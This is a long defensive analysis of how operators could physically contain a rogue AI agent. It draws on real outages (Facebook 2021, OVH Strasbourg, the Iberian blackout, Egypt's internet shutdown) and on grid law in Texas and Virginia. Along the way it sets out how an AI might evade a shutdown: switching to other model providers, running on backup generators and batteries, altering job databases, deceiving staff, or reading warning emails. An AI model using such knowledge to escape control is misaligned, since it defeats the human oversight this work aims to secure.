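On 20 August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published guidance for organisations that use AI agents (MLex, *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning*, 2026). The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly on an agent that behaves unexpectedly (CIR Magazine, *NCSC*).

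An agent consists of a fairly small program, often called a harness, and a large model that the program uses to decide what to do next. The two may run on different companies' computers, so it is not always obvious where to shut the agent down. According to Gulf News, the NCSC warns that ending the agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also have to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the machines running the model.

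Breaking one link may not be enough either. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in the Arizona Daily Star that a harness can be just 20 or 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the first. He concludes that the only guaranteed kill switch would be shutting down the whole internet. That is true of a harness that has already spread to unknown computers, but one still on its owner's machines can reach a second model only if the owner's network allows the connection.

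Much of the NCSC's advice is about setting up that network beforehand. It recommends blocking all connections by default where possible and allowing only those the task requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should, where they can, keep the agents, their supporting systems and the model service separate. Engineers can then cut the link between them without changing anything else. DIGIT describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, where the model runs on the organisation's own premises. A similar scale for hardware ends with machines that run only the agent.

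An agent at the top of both scales would be easy to stop physically, because everything it needs would be on a few known machines that no other work depends on. Few businesses are likely to go that far, since an agent with no outside connection can't book a flight or answer a customer's email. The NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the controls, which is a good reason to have a breaker that can cut the power in addition to a firewall.

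OpenAI says that when its monitoring produces an alert of the most serious kind, the activity in question should be paused unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Gulf News presents this rule as a useful example that still depends on detection and execution. The rule helps during an outage because staff who can't log in to investigate can't clear the alert, so the activity should stop. But the 30 minutes begin when somebody is paged, so if the paging system fails, the agent could keep running without anybody knowing.

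### Facebook locks itself out, October 2021

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is the best-known case of a company that lost its software controls and had to send people to the machines. Its engineers were trying to restore a network rather than shut something down, but people trying to contain an AI would face much the same obstacles in reaching the equipment.

Facebook's 2021 outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time, according to Communications of the ACM. Facebook (2021) explains that somebody issued a command during routine maintenance that was meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. A checking program should have blocked the command but had a bug.

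A second failure followed within moments. Facebook's smaller sites answer domain name system (DNS) queries, which turn a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a machine. A site stops advertising itself to the internet if it loses contact with the data centres, because that normally means it has a bad connection. With the whole backbone down, every site did this at once. The DNS servers were still running, but no one outside Facebook could reach them.

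Engineers could not fix the outage remotely, because their usual connection to the data centres ran over the network that had failed. Many of their diagnostic tools also needed DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Facebook's out-of-band network, meant for such emergencies, was down as well.

The company has not explained why. In *FB Outage AAR I* (2021), a post to the Outages-discussion mailing list, a network engineer guessed that the staff did not have the numerical addresses of the out-of-band equipment and had expected to look them up in the address book. If so, a printed list might have saved hours. But this was an outsider's guess, made the day after, and a backup network can share a weakness with the main one in other ways.

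Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access. The company writes that it took extra time to activate the "secure access protocols" that let people in and allowed them to work on the equipment. It does not say how long this delay lasted, but APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes* puts the whole outage at about six hours.

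Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees could not get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Data Center Dynamics reported that employees could not use a security login based on Facebook itself, and many outlets reported that engineers could not enter the data centres. Facebook's account does not mention badges and describes entry as slow, not impossible. The two versions are compatible, since offices and data centres may have different locks. But the badge reports mostly concern offices, so they do not prove that a failed badge system kept engineers away from the servers.

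Facebook thought better security on every other day was worth the delay, which is reasonable for a company that expects burglars and hackers far more often than a total network failure. The tradeoff would be different with a rogue AI running in the building, because the same security would delay the people trying to switch it off.

The outage would have only partly contained such an AI. One mistaken command cut every data centre off from the internet, so a deliberate command could presumably do the same. But the machines still had power. Consumption at individual data centres reportedly fell by tens of megawatts, which is consistent with mostly idle servers. An AI in one of them could have kept computing but could no longer have reached the outside world, and engineers elsewhere could not have logged in to see what it was doing.

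### How a badge opens a door

When someone holds a badge to a reader, the reader sends the badge's number to a controller, a small computer that checks whether the badge may open that door and, if so, releases the lock. A central server keeps the controllers' lists of permitted badges up to date. If every controller has its own copy of the list, the doors still work when the server fails. A commenter on Schneier's *Facebook Is Down* (2021), who claimed to have installed many such systems, wrote that they are supposed to work this way. An anonymous comment is weak evidence of how doors work in most buildings, but a security manager could test a building's doors in an afternoon by unplugging the server.

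How long a door system keeps working after it loses its connection to the server depends on its design. A controller that has to check each entry with the server stops admitting people immediately. One that stores its own list may work for weeks, but only for people already on it, so it would admit a technician who works there every night but not an electrician from another city. Even when the door system is working normally, the electrician could be kept out if the office that approves visitors has lost its records.

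In a power cut, some electric locks open and others stay shut. Designers tend to choose locks that stay shut for rooms full of valuable equipment, while making sure that people inside can always get out. Opening such a door from the corridor then requires a battery or a metal key.

Ogg (2021), another engineer in the mailing-list discussion of Facebook's outage, argued that the tools controlling access to a building should not be on the same network as the service the building provides. This separation would also help against a rogue AI, because taking over the servers would not by itself give the AI access to the system that controls entry to the server hall.

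Facebook's engineers had to repair the routers, so they needed permission to change the settings. Somebody who only wants to turn machines off can open a breaker without that permission.

### The fire in Strasbourg, March 2021

OVHcloud is a French company that rents out servers. Shortly after midnight on 10 March 2021, a fire started in the power rooms of SBG2, one of four working data-centre buildings on its Strasbourg site. The firefighters could not use large amounts of water until the electricity was off. Everyone involved wanted the power off, and the telephones, banks and public offices were working normally, so the case gives a rough idea of how long a physical stop can take without any added delay from administrative failures.

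The most detailed chronology is in *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by BEA-RI, the French government body that investigates industrial accidents.

| Time | What happened | Minutes after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 00:35 | Fire alarm sounds in the guard post | – |
| 00:42 | OVH calls the fire service | – |
| 00:52 | The fire service alerts the electricity company | – |
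| 00:58 | Order to cut the site's power | 0 |
| 01:13 | OVH staff disable backup power in SBG2 | 15 |
| 01:27 | The electricity company's crew arrives | 29 |
| 01:28 | OVH staff disable backup power in the other buildings | 30 |
| 01:50 | The electricity company cuts the supply to the site | 52 |
| 02:14 | SBG2 still has current | 76 |
| About 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by the investigators' estimate | 92 |
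| 03:28 | No current anywhere on the site | 150 |

The last two lines give different times for when the power was off. The investigators estimate that this was an hour and a half after the order. The fire service's report also gives 03:28, and Data Center Dynamics (2022) summarises this as a delay of nearly three hours from the start of the fire. Some customers told the magazine that their services had kept running well into the small hours while the building burned, so an AI on those servers could have kept running too.

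Several things caused the delay. The site had no main switch that people could easily reach during a fire. The electricity company said its staff could not work on the small substation feeding SBG2 because it belonged to OVH. By the time the crew arrived, the fire was also too close to the equipment. The electricity company had to disconnect the site remotely at the next substation up the line.

Cutting the grid supply would not have been enough. The site's diesel generators started automatically whenever the grid failed, even during a fire, so OVH's staff had to disable them first. The site also had rooms full of charged batteries. These lasted roughly 20 minutes, but nobody on the scene knew exactly how long they would last.

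If people work on the grid supply and the generators at the same time, the wait is

T = max(t_grid, t_generators) + t_batteries

where each t on the right is the time needed to deal with that source, and the batteries start to drain only when both of the others have gone. In Strasbourg this gives 52 + 20 = 72 minutes, or about 02:10, which fits well with the current still present at 02:14. Disabling the generators faster would not have helped, because the grid supply took longer. A switch for the batteries would have saved 20 minutes.

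A calm crew shutting down an AI might be much quicker than the people at Strasbourg, where heat and smoke kept them away from switchgear they could have reached on an ordinary night. Other parts of the response went well. The electricity company answered the telephone, its remote controls worked, and OVH quickly found electrical specialists to help the firefighters. If the telephone network had been down, somebody would have had to drive to the electricity company before it could do anything.

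### Batteries, generators and the emergency button

A data centre is hard to switch off because its designers spent a lot of money to keep it running. If the grid fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply take over instantly to cover a short gap. Gouvernement du Québec's *PE-11 Alimentation d'urgence* (2026), a security standard for public bodies, says the supply can be used to allow either an orderly shutdown or a switch to a longer-lasting source of power.

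That longer-lasting source is usually a set of generators. According to a photograph caption credited to OVH on Baxtel, a website that lists data centres, the generators at another Strasbourg building, SBG3, can run for 48 hours at full load. So if an electricity company cut off such a building and nobody disabled the generators, the machines might keep running for two days, or longer if more fuel was delivered.

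Backup power sometimes fails. On 9 November 2017, OVH's chief executive reported that two of the company's Strasbourg buildings had lost both of their grid connections and that both sets of generators had also developed faults (quoted in Carnino and Marquet, 2019). But in 2021 the power at the same site stayed on when everyone wanted it off, so people planning to contain an AI should assume that the backup will work.

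An emergency power-off switch, typically a covered button near an exit, disconnects the equipment in a room from the grid, the generators and the batteries at once. This reduces the sum above to the time it takes to reach the button.

Many data centres have no obvious emergency power-off button. Data Center Dynamics had heard that leaving it out was common practice, because someone might press it by mistake and shut down every service in the room. The magazine accepted this concern but thought it plainly dangerous to have no way to cut the power.

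The US National Electrical Code, a model text that states and cities adopt with their own changes, covers computer rooms in Article 645. The article calls for controls, within firefighters' reach, that cut both mains and battery power to all the computing equipment in the room. But it binds only designers who want to use its more relaxed wiring rules, so a data centre can lawfully have no such controls. For sites that must not go down by accident, the article also accepts a substitute for the remote controls. The conditions include an approved procedure for cutting the power and qualified staff on the premises at all hours.

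When operators need to contain an AI, a button has the weakness that anyone in the room can press it, including a confused visitor or someone the AI has deceived. A procedure is safer against mistakes, but it requires people who know it and can open its documents, which many firms keep on a server.

### What an operator needs on the premises

The guard in Strasbourg reached the power room two minutes after the alarm and found it full of black smoke. Two technicians were also on duty, and BEA-RI credits all three with confirming the fire and raising the alarm quickly. None of this required a network login, but it did require people on site, which a building run entirely from a distant control room would not have had.

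In an AI emergency, a guard at a staffed post could also take a call on a landline, compare a visitor's face with a printed list, and hand over metal keys to the halls and the switchgear if the badge readers are dead. The keys need to be in the building, because a set at headquarters is of little use if nobody can get there.

Whoever has the keys also needs to know what to switch off, and in what order. Printed drawings should show which breaker feeds which hall, how to stop the generators from starting, and how long the batteries last, and they need regular corrections. OVH had last declared its generators and batteries to the authorities in 2016 and had put up new buildings since, so a drawing from that year would have misled the firefighters. In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) says that after the fire it rewrote its documents on electrical installations and cut-offs so that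 the emergency services could understand them.

In a large data centre, a drawing can't show which machines an AI is using at a given moment, because software moves jobs between servers all the time and the only record of where they are is in a database. If that database is down, or if the AI may have altered it, the staff can still switch off the whole hall. They may hesitate, because that would also cut off everyone else using it. At the worst point of the Strasbourg outage, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable, and BEA-RI notes that some of the users who depend on a data centre may be of vital importance.

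Vermeer thinks a company might never use its kill switch if it could be blamed for the disruption but not for the harm that followed from leaving the AI running. He implies that the law should make operators liable for failing to act. *The Law of Stop* proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop at every site where people could halt an AI agent. A switch that shut down less would also help. OVH told the investigators that it was working on separate power cut-offs for each zone of a data centre, so that firefighters could shut down one zone without disconnecting customers in the others.

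Staff also need practice with the specific kind of failure they will face. Facebook had for years run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These helped it bring everything back without a second crash, but it had never simulated the loss of the backbone. BEA-RI recommends testing emergency plans regularly, preferably with the fire service. OVH had the emergency services visit all its sites within four months of the fire.

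A useful drill for an AI emergency would start at night with badges, logins and office telephones switched off. The night shift would have to get into one data hall and cut its power, including generators and batteries, using only what was in the guard post, while somebody timed them.

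## Cutting the electricity to data centres in Texas and Virginia

If nobody inside a data centre can or will switch it off, the electricity company can cut the supply from outside, using its own switches on the line. A large data centre usually has its own high-voltage connection, so the company can cut it off without blacking out the neighbours. The AI may still run on batteries and then generators until somebody disables them or the fuel runs out.

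### Who can disconnect a large customer

A grid operator balances electricity supply and demand across a region but does not own the wires. The operator for most of Texas is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and the operator for Virginia is PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of 13 states. A grid operator can instruct a transmission owner, such as Dominion Energy in Virginia, to disconnect customers. A dispatcher in the owner's control room then opens a breaker, a switch that can interrupt the full current. If the remote control has failed, a crew drives to the substation and opens the breaker by hand.

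Details differ between companies, but the usual channels are these:

| Step | Channel | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Government asks the grid operator to cut off a site | Telephone or email | Public |
| Grid operator instructs the transmission owner | Dedicated lines between control rooms | Private |
| Dispatcher opens the breaker | Control system on the company's fibre or radio | Mostly private, though some companies lease lines |
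| Dispatcher sends a crew | Company radio or mobile phone | Either |
| Someone warns the data centre | Telephone or email | Public |

The middle of this chain should survive a failure of the public telephone network. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's reliability standards, requires control rooms to have a second way of talking to each other. It also requires staff to repeat spoken orders back, which catches a misheard substation name but not a forged order. A dedicated line protects better against forgery because few outsiders can call on it.

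The first step is weaker, because a government official is an outsider. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) finds that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre. A grid operator would therefore have no obvious office to expect the call from, and would need the same call-back list or codes as a night manager receiving an order from a minister.

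The dispatcher also needs a record of which breaker feeds which site. A data centre may appear in the company's files under the name of an obscure subsidiary. On 12 October 2026, PJM started a registry, and utilities must report to it any customers using large amounts of power at one site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. PJM wants the registry for planning, but a printed copy in each control room would also help in an AI emergency.

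### What Texas law allows

Texas has gone further than most places in preparing to disconnect data centres. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, has different provisions for different sites, and only some require a site to give up its grid supply. Utility Dive summarised the law's main requirement more simply, as compulsory power cuts for large, non-critical users when the grid runs short.

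| Provision | Sites covered | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection equipment | Customers connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, whatever their size | During "firm load shed" | The utility can cut their supply |
| Backup or reduction | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, with backup for at least half their demand | In a grid emergency, after ERCOT has used almost all its market services | The site runs its generators or uses less power |
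| Paid reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 megawatts | Before an expected emergency, with 24 hours' notice | The site uses less power until the emergency ends |
| Shared power plants | New large sites that share an existing plant | Under conditions that the state sets for each site | The site may have to use less power |

The equipment rule is the most useful for stopping an AI. The utility must have a protocol for cutting off the customer, and must install any equipment needed to do so before connecting the customer. Critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt. Under the law, utilities should also confer with the customer where feasible to coordinate the cut. Conferring is sensible in a power shortage, but it could warn a rogue AI that can read the data centre's email.

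Firm load shed means cutting off customers who expect continuous service, because there is not enough electricity for everyone. The equipment rule would therefore not authorise anyone to use the switch against a rogue AI while the grid had plenty of power. If the AI caused a shortage, perhaps by attacking power stations, ERCOT could order cuts, but the legal basis would disappear once supply recovered, which might be weeks before the AI was neutralised.

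ERCOT would probably also face objections if it stretched its powers. Utility Dive describes a 2026 dispute over rules for keeping data centres connected during grid disturbances. An objector argued that ERCOT should not directly regulate businesses that take no part in the wholesale market. A lawyer on the state commission's staff answered that the authority the commission had delegated to ERCOT was enough. That is plausible for rules about voltage, which affects the grid, but much less so for an order about what a customer's computers are doing.

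Texas officials could also disconnect the data centre with its owner's consent. In a declared disaster, the governor can commandeer private property, which might be a better legal basis than Senate Bill 6, though nobody has tested it for this purpose. The breaker works the same way whatever the legal basis, but the utility's lawyers could spend the first few hours deciding whether to let the dispatcher use it.

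*Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.076* requires the state's utility commission to divide the burden of emergency power cuts among the utilities. *Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.077* (2021) requires utilities to practise these cuts in at least one simulated or tabletop exercise each summer and each winter. Adding a scenario with one named data centre and no power shortage would take little extra work. The scenario would differ from the usual emergency cut, in which a utility has to reduce demand by a certain number of megawatts. In the usual kind of cut, the utility cannot tell individual customers whether or when they will lose power, according to a notice on the website of the electricity retailer Gexa Energy.

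#### The commission's rules and the 30-minute order

The Public Utility Commission of Texas has been turning the law into detailed rules, and adopted the main connection standards on 18 September 2026. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and extended developers' deadlines for starting to draw power. The law had already set the size threshold at 75 megawatts unless the commission chose a lower one.

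On 23 July the commission decided a case that comes closer to a shutdown rule, involving a 260-megawatt AI data centre next to a wind farm of about the same capacity. Utility Dive reports that the site must be able to cut all its power use within 30 minutes during a grid emergency, by physically opening a breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when feasible. The developer, Crusoe, and the company that will run the site objected that taking all of it offline was disproportionate.

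The order has much of what an AI shutdown would need, including a deadline and a physical fallback. The 30-minute deadline is shorter than the 52 minutes it took to cut the grid supply in Strasbourg. But shedding load only means that a site stops drawing power from the grid. Chris Talley, co-founder of the firm GridTracker, thinks the order means that these sites now in effect need enough backup power to run for a meaningful period without the grid, though he called this an untested assumption. If he is right, the order makes data centres easier to disconnect but also leads them to install backup power, which makes them harder to shut down.

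The new equipment rule may apply to few sites so far. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, published by the energy policy campaign group Life:Powered, cites an estimate of about 3,400 megawatts of data centres running in Texas. Many of them must have connected before 2026. ERCOT stopped approving new connections of 75 megawatts or more on 3 August 2026, during an audit, and National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the pause had ended. Utilities can still disconnect the older sites, but the law does not require them to prepare a protocol for doing so.

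### Virginia's data centres leave the grid

PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, has less power to single out data centres. It had proposed to cut off certain large new users first in an emergency if they had not arranged matching new generation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026 because it thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC commissioner David Rosner nevertheless told Utility Dive that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, and asked state regulators to write clear rules.

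A great many data centres in Virginia stopped taking power from the grid on the evening of 10 July 2024, after a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. A permanent fault followed, according to Power Magazine. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage across the area.

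The dips caused data centres to switch to backup power. Many of their uninterruptible power supplies count disturbances and transfer the whole site after the third within about a minute. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" design. The sites that switched stayed on backup power until staff reconnected them by hand.

The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, more than most nuclear reactors produce. NERC's *Incident Review* warns grid operators that they could lose large amounts of demand like this even when a fault clears normally. NS Energy's summary of the review notes that engineers had planned for the sudden loss of big power stations but not of so many customers.

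Most of the demand that disappeared from the grid had moved to the sites' own equipment. This is good evidence that losing the grid does not by itself stop a data centre, because many sites switched at once and without warning. It is weaker evidence about how long a site can keep running, because the grid was available again soon afterwards. The event did not test how long the fuel would last or whether every generator would run for days.

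The event also gives a rough idea of how many sites a grid operator could safely disconnect at once. The operator might need to disconnect several, because the owners of important systems often spread them over data centres hundreds of miles apart, as the American Security Project notes. When demand drops suddenly, power stations briefly produce too much electricity, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. Power stations automatically reduce their output, but those already at their minimum cannot, so operators also have to switch off equipment that supports the voltage.

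A still larger group of data centres disconnected from the grid on 22 July 2026, again after a fault that had cleared normally. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30. Officials who wanted to disconnect 6,000 megawatts, for example, could therefore do it in four blocks of 1,500 megawatts, nine minutes apart, finishing 27 minutes after the first block. These figures are only an illustration, because the safe amount depends on the weather, the time of day and which lines are in service.

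Grid companies want these accidental disconnections to stop. Texas regulators voted 5–0 on 9 July 2026 to require large computing sites to stay connected through grid disturbances, a rule that technology companies say could cost them billions of dollars (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). Such rules should not interfere with deliberately cutting a site's power, because the site cannot draw power through an open breaker.

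### Generators and fuel

How long a data centre can run without the grid depends on the fuel its generators use. Most backup generators burn diesel stored on site. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation at data centres and other large sites. That is over ten times the estimate for all the data centres running in Texas.

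Some newer sites have on-site generation for everyday use. The wind farm in the July order has a capacity of 265.5 megawatts, slightly more than the data centre it was to serve needs, though two data centres on that site would together need about 525 megawatts. ERCOT's new connection process also allows for customers who build their own power plants. Utility Dive quotes ERCOT as saying that a site with no grid connection would generally fall outside that process. ERCOT could not cut power to such a site by ordering a breaker opened.

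Diesel is the easiest of these supplies to exhaust. The generators at one Strasbourg building could run for 48 hours at full load, as the previous section mentioned. Give the 260-megawatt Texas site the same endurance and assume that its generators burn 70 US gallons for each megawatt-hour, a typical figure for large diesel sets. One day's fuel is then

260 MW × 24 hours × 70 gallons = 436,800 gallons

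A road tanker carries roughly 7,500 gallons of diesel, so the site would need about 58 tankers a day, or one every 25 minutes. Somebody has to order the diesel, the depot has to load it, drivers have to turn up, and the supplier has to expect to be paid.

The site can stretch its fuel by doing less. If *S* is the number of hours the tanks last at full load, and the site runs at a fraction *f* of full load, the endurance is approximately

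E = S / f

The generators are less efficient at low load, so the real time is somewhat shorter. The table assumes that the tanks are full when the grid supply stops. The last two rows also assume that a supplier keeps the tanks full on credit for seven days, which is an invented figure, and then refuses to deliver more.

| Fuel deliveries | Load | Generators stop after |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full | 2 days |
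| None | Half | About 4 days |
| On credit for a week | Full | 9 days |
| On credit for a week | Half | About 11 days |

If payments worked normally, fuel deliveries could in principle keep the machines running until the generators wore out. A payments failure therefore helps containment here, although it may take more than a week. An AI that controlled its own workload could also pause less important jobs to make the same fuel last longer. To stop the machines sooner, police can block the entrance with their cars and turn the tankers away, or someone inside can use an emergency power-off switch.

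Problems with office computers can quickly disrupt fuel supply. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut its pipeline for five days after criminals attacked its business network. The company said this was to contain the attack. CNN reported that the billing system had also been affected and that the company worried that it couldn't charge customers correctly. The pumps could apparently still have run. The case suggests that suppliers may stop deliveries well before the week of credit in the example runs out.

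The shortage would also affect hospitals, telephone companies and the police, because they need the same diesel and fuel depots would be unable to check any customer's account. Officials would need a list of customers who get fuel first and a government promise to pay later, both of which can be on paper.

Other kinds of on-site generation are harder to stop by cutting off their fuel. A gas-fired plant draws fuel continuously from a pipeline and normally pays afterwards, so a payments failure of a few days might make no difference. To stop the plant, officials would have to persuade a gas company to close a valve, which means reaching another control room and convincing its staff that the order is genuine. A wind farm has no fuel supply to cut off. Senate Bill 6 helps a little by requiring large new sites to tell their utility about backup generators that could meet at least half of their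 demand, and requiring the utility to pass this on to ERCOT. Responders with access to that information would know roughly what else they needed to switch off.

### Federal emergency powers

The US government has two main emergency powers over electricity, and Congress designed neither of them for shutting down a customer's computers.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary act in wartime or when a shortage of electricity, generating equipment or fuel creates an emergency. It also covers emergencies with "other causes", so a rogue AI might qualify. However, the section authorises the secretary to order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, and does not mention cutting off a customer. Government lawyers could argue that an order to deliver power to hospitals implies an order not to deliver it to the data centre,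 but this would be a strained reading if there were enough power for both.

During a winter storm in late January 2026, the department issued section 202(c) orders that allowed ERCOT, and then grid operators further east, to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. The EIS Council (2024) reports that the energy secretary's advisory board had recommended in July 2024 that the department review its Federal Power Act authority, so that it could draw on data centres' backup capacity in public emergencies.

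An order of that kind frees power for other customers by having the data centre run its generators, so the machines stay on, whereas containment requires them to be off. It may let them stay on longer, because air-quality permits normally limit how many hours a diesel generator may run and a section 202(c) order can override those limits. The January orders are still useful as a rehearsal, because they gave grid operators a reason to find out which sites have generators and whom to call there.

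Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, applies once the president declares a "grid security emergency" in writing. The energy secretary can then order emergency measures to protect or restore the reliability of the most important parts of the grid, including those that supply military bases. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it.

These measures could plausibly include disconnecting a data centre, but only in certain kinds of emergency. The definition of an emergency covers physical attacks on the grid, geomagnetic storms, electromagnetic pulses, and malicious acts that use electronic communications to disrupt systems the grid needs. It would probably cover an AI breaking into utilities' control systems, but probably not one copying itself between servers or emptying bank accounts.

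Lawyers might also argue about whether an AI can commit a malicious act. If they could not agree, the government might have to rely on the owner's consent or on the sort of pressure that worked on Anthropic in June. Neither section requires a payment system, and a president can sign a declaration on paper, but the secretary still has to get the order to control room staff who will recognise it.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

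If officials could not tell which data centre the AI was in, they might consider cutting power to a whole region, which is in the most severe of Gruetzemacher's three classes of response. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing physical controls for shutting down energy infrastructure quickly, and backup supplies of food, medicine and power, because leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable.

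At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Card terminals that needed mains power stopped immediately. Battery-powered terminals worked only until the shop lost its connection to its bank, and many shops that stayed open accepted only cash. Cash machines had also lost power, so people had only the cash they were carrying.

Telephones failed more gradually, because mobile masts have batteries that typically last a few hours. Coverage got worse during the afternoon as the batteries ran down. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, measured an immediate fall in internet traffic of about half in Portugal and 60% in Spain, compared with a week earlier. Within five hours, traffic had fallen by about 90% in Portugal and 80% in Spain. Much of it fell because homes and offices had no power for their own equipment, so the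 figures overstate how much of the network had failed.

Grid operators could still work during the blackout in Spain and Portugal because their control rooms have backup power and private communications for such emergencies. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, records that a line from France was live again 11 minutes after the collapse and the link from Morocco after 31. Hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power supplied other parts of the network. Portugal's first attempts to restart its own plants failed, but its transmission grid was back at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's at about 4 a.m. The restoration took less than 16 hours, so it does not show that operators could have kept working for several days without shops, wages or mobile phones.

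Data centres in both countries switched to their generators. An AI in a data centre with 48 hours of diesel would have had power long after the phone masts outside stopped working, and the people looking for it would have been without telephones for most of that time. A regional power cut makes sense mainly against machines without backup power, such as home computers.

Operators restore power to a region one substation at a time, so they could reconnect the phone masts, hospitals and shops while leaving the data centre's breaker open. They could padlock the breaker and attach a tag with the reason for the next shift.

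## Cutting the network in Egypt, Afghanistan and Iran

Opening a breaker stops only machines that someone has found. If a rogue AI had copies in unknown places, a government could instead cut the network those copies use to communicate and spread. Several governments have disconnected their whole countries, usually to hinder protests and in one case, the authorities said, to prevent immorality. Their engineers took the same steps that containing an AI would require.

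### How a government cuts a country off

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. These announcements, called routes, pass from network to network, so a computer in Brazil can find one in Cairo. In many countries only a few carriers connect everyone else to the outside world, and a government that controls those carriers can cut off the country in three ways.

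- **Withdrawing routes.** Engineers tell their routers to stop announcing the country's addresses, and other networks no longer know where to send data for them.
- **Discarding traffic.** The routes stay in place, but equipment at the border throws the data away when it arrives.
- **Disconnecting cables.** Someone unplugs or switches off the equipment at an exchange, where networks connect to each other, or at a landing station, where an undersea cable comes ashore.

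*Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) points out that physical disconnection usually requires people at every site, and the sites may be far apart. The software methods need only a few engineers who can log in to their own company's routers, and don't require a bank, a population register or a land record.

### Egypt, January 2011

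Egypt's government disconnected the country from the internet just after midnight on Friday 28 January 2011, before a day of large protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Dainotti and colleagues counted 2,928 blocks of Egyptian internet addresses that were visible the previous evening. About 2,500 of them disappeared within 20 minutes, starting at 12:12 a.m. local time, and only 176 were left by 1:30 a.m. Scientific American reported that five large providers went down about three minutes apart.

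The orders went to the providers individually, and their licences obliged them to obey. An industry insider quoted in the New York Times article *Egypt Leaders Found ‘Off’ Switch for Internet* (Glanz and Markoff, 2011) said the companies had less than an hour's notice. At least one, Vodafone, was very reluctant to comply. Officials told it that if it refused, they would cut it off themselves through Telecom Egypt, the state company that owned nearly all the country's fibre, and that this would take much longer to undo. Vodafone's routes disappeared along with those of the other providers.

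The threat also gave providers little reason to spend time checking an order's signature, because they could expect the state company to carry out the order anyway. A government that doesn't own the cables would have to rely more on providers believing that its orders are genuine.

Most of Egypt's domestic internet also failed when the international links were cut, because Egyptian networks constantly depended on email servers and name directories in other countries. The American University in Cairo could still update its website, which was on a server in Egypt, but its email, its mobile phones and a radio frequency reserved for its security teams did not work. Ahmed ElShabrawy, who ran an internet company, realised that he could link servers inside Egypt with an old messaging program, but he had no copy because he had always assumed that he could download it when he needed it.

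*Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011) reports that banks and government offices using the big providers lost their international connections. One smaller provider, Noor Group, kept all 83 of its routes. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange and two large banks, and people speculated that the government had spared Noor because of them. Nobody confirmed this, and late on 31 January Noor's routes also disappeared.

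The routes came back on the morning of 2 February, most of them within half an hour. On 31 January a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that take instructions from a controller, had begun scanning the internet from thousands of machines around the world. Dainotti and colleagues noticed that infected computers in Egypt took no part while the country was offline, because the controller's instructions couldn't reach them, and apparently joined in once the connection returned. The shutdown had contained the infection for days without removing it, which is why Gruetzemacher wants a rogue AI neutralised before anyone lifts the restrictions.

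Some infected Egyptian machines kept sending data out during the shutdown. Withdrawing a route stops data from coming in but doesn't necessarily stop it from leaving. An ordinary file transfer would fail because it needs replies, but a government trying to contain an AI would still want to block both directions.

### Afghanistan, September 2025

The Taliban authorities began cutting fibre connections province by province on 15 September 2025. The first province was Balkh, where the governor's spokesman said the Taliban leader had ordered the cut to "prevent vice". The cut extended to the whole country at about 5 p.m. on Monday 29 September.

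Belson (2025), in *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*, used Cloudflare data to time the shutdown in Afghanistan. Two-thirds of the country's announced address blocks disappeared in the first 20 minutes, and most of the rest over the next hour and a half. Traffic from Kabul lasted about half an hour longer than traffic from other regions, possibly because one mobile company's network went down slowly. Shikhani (2025), in *Afghanistan Goes Dark As Taliban Imposes Nationwide Communications Blackout*, explains that mobile phones used the same fibre system, so most of them stopped working too. In Dawn's *Taliban authorities shut down communications across Afghanistan* (2025), an official speaking before the shutdown says it would affect eight or nine thousand telecommunications "pillars", presumably phone masts.

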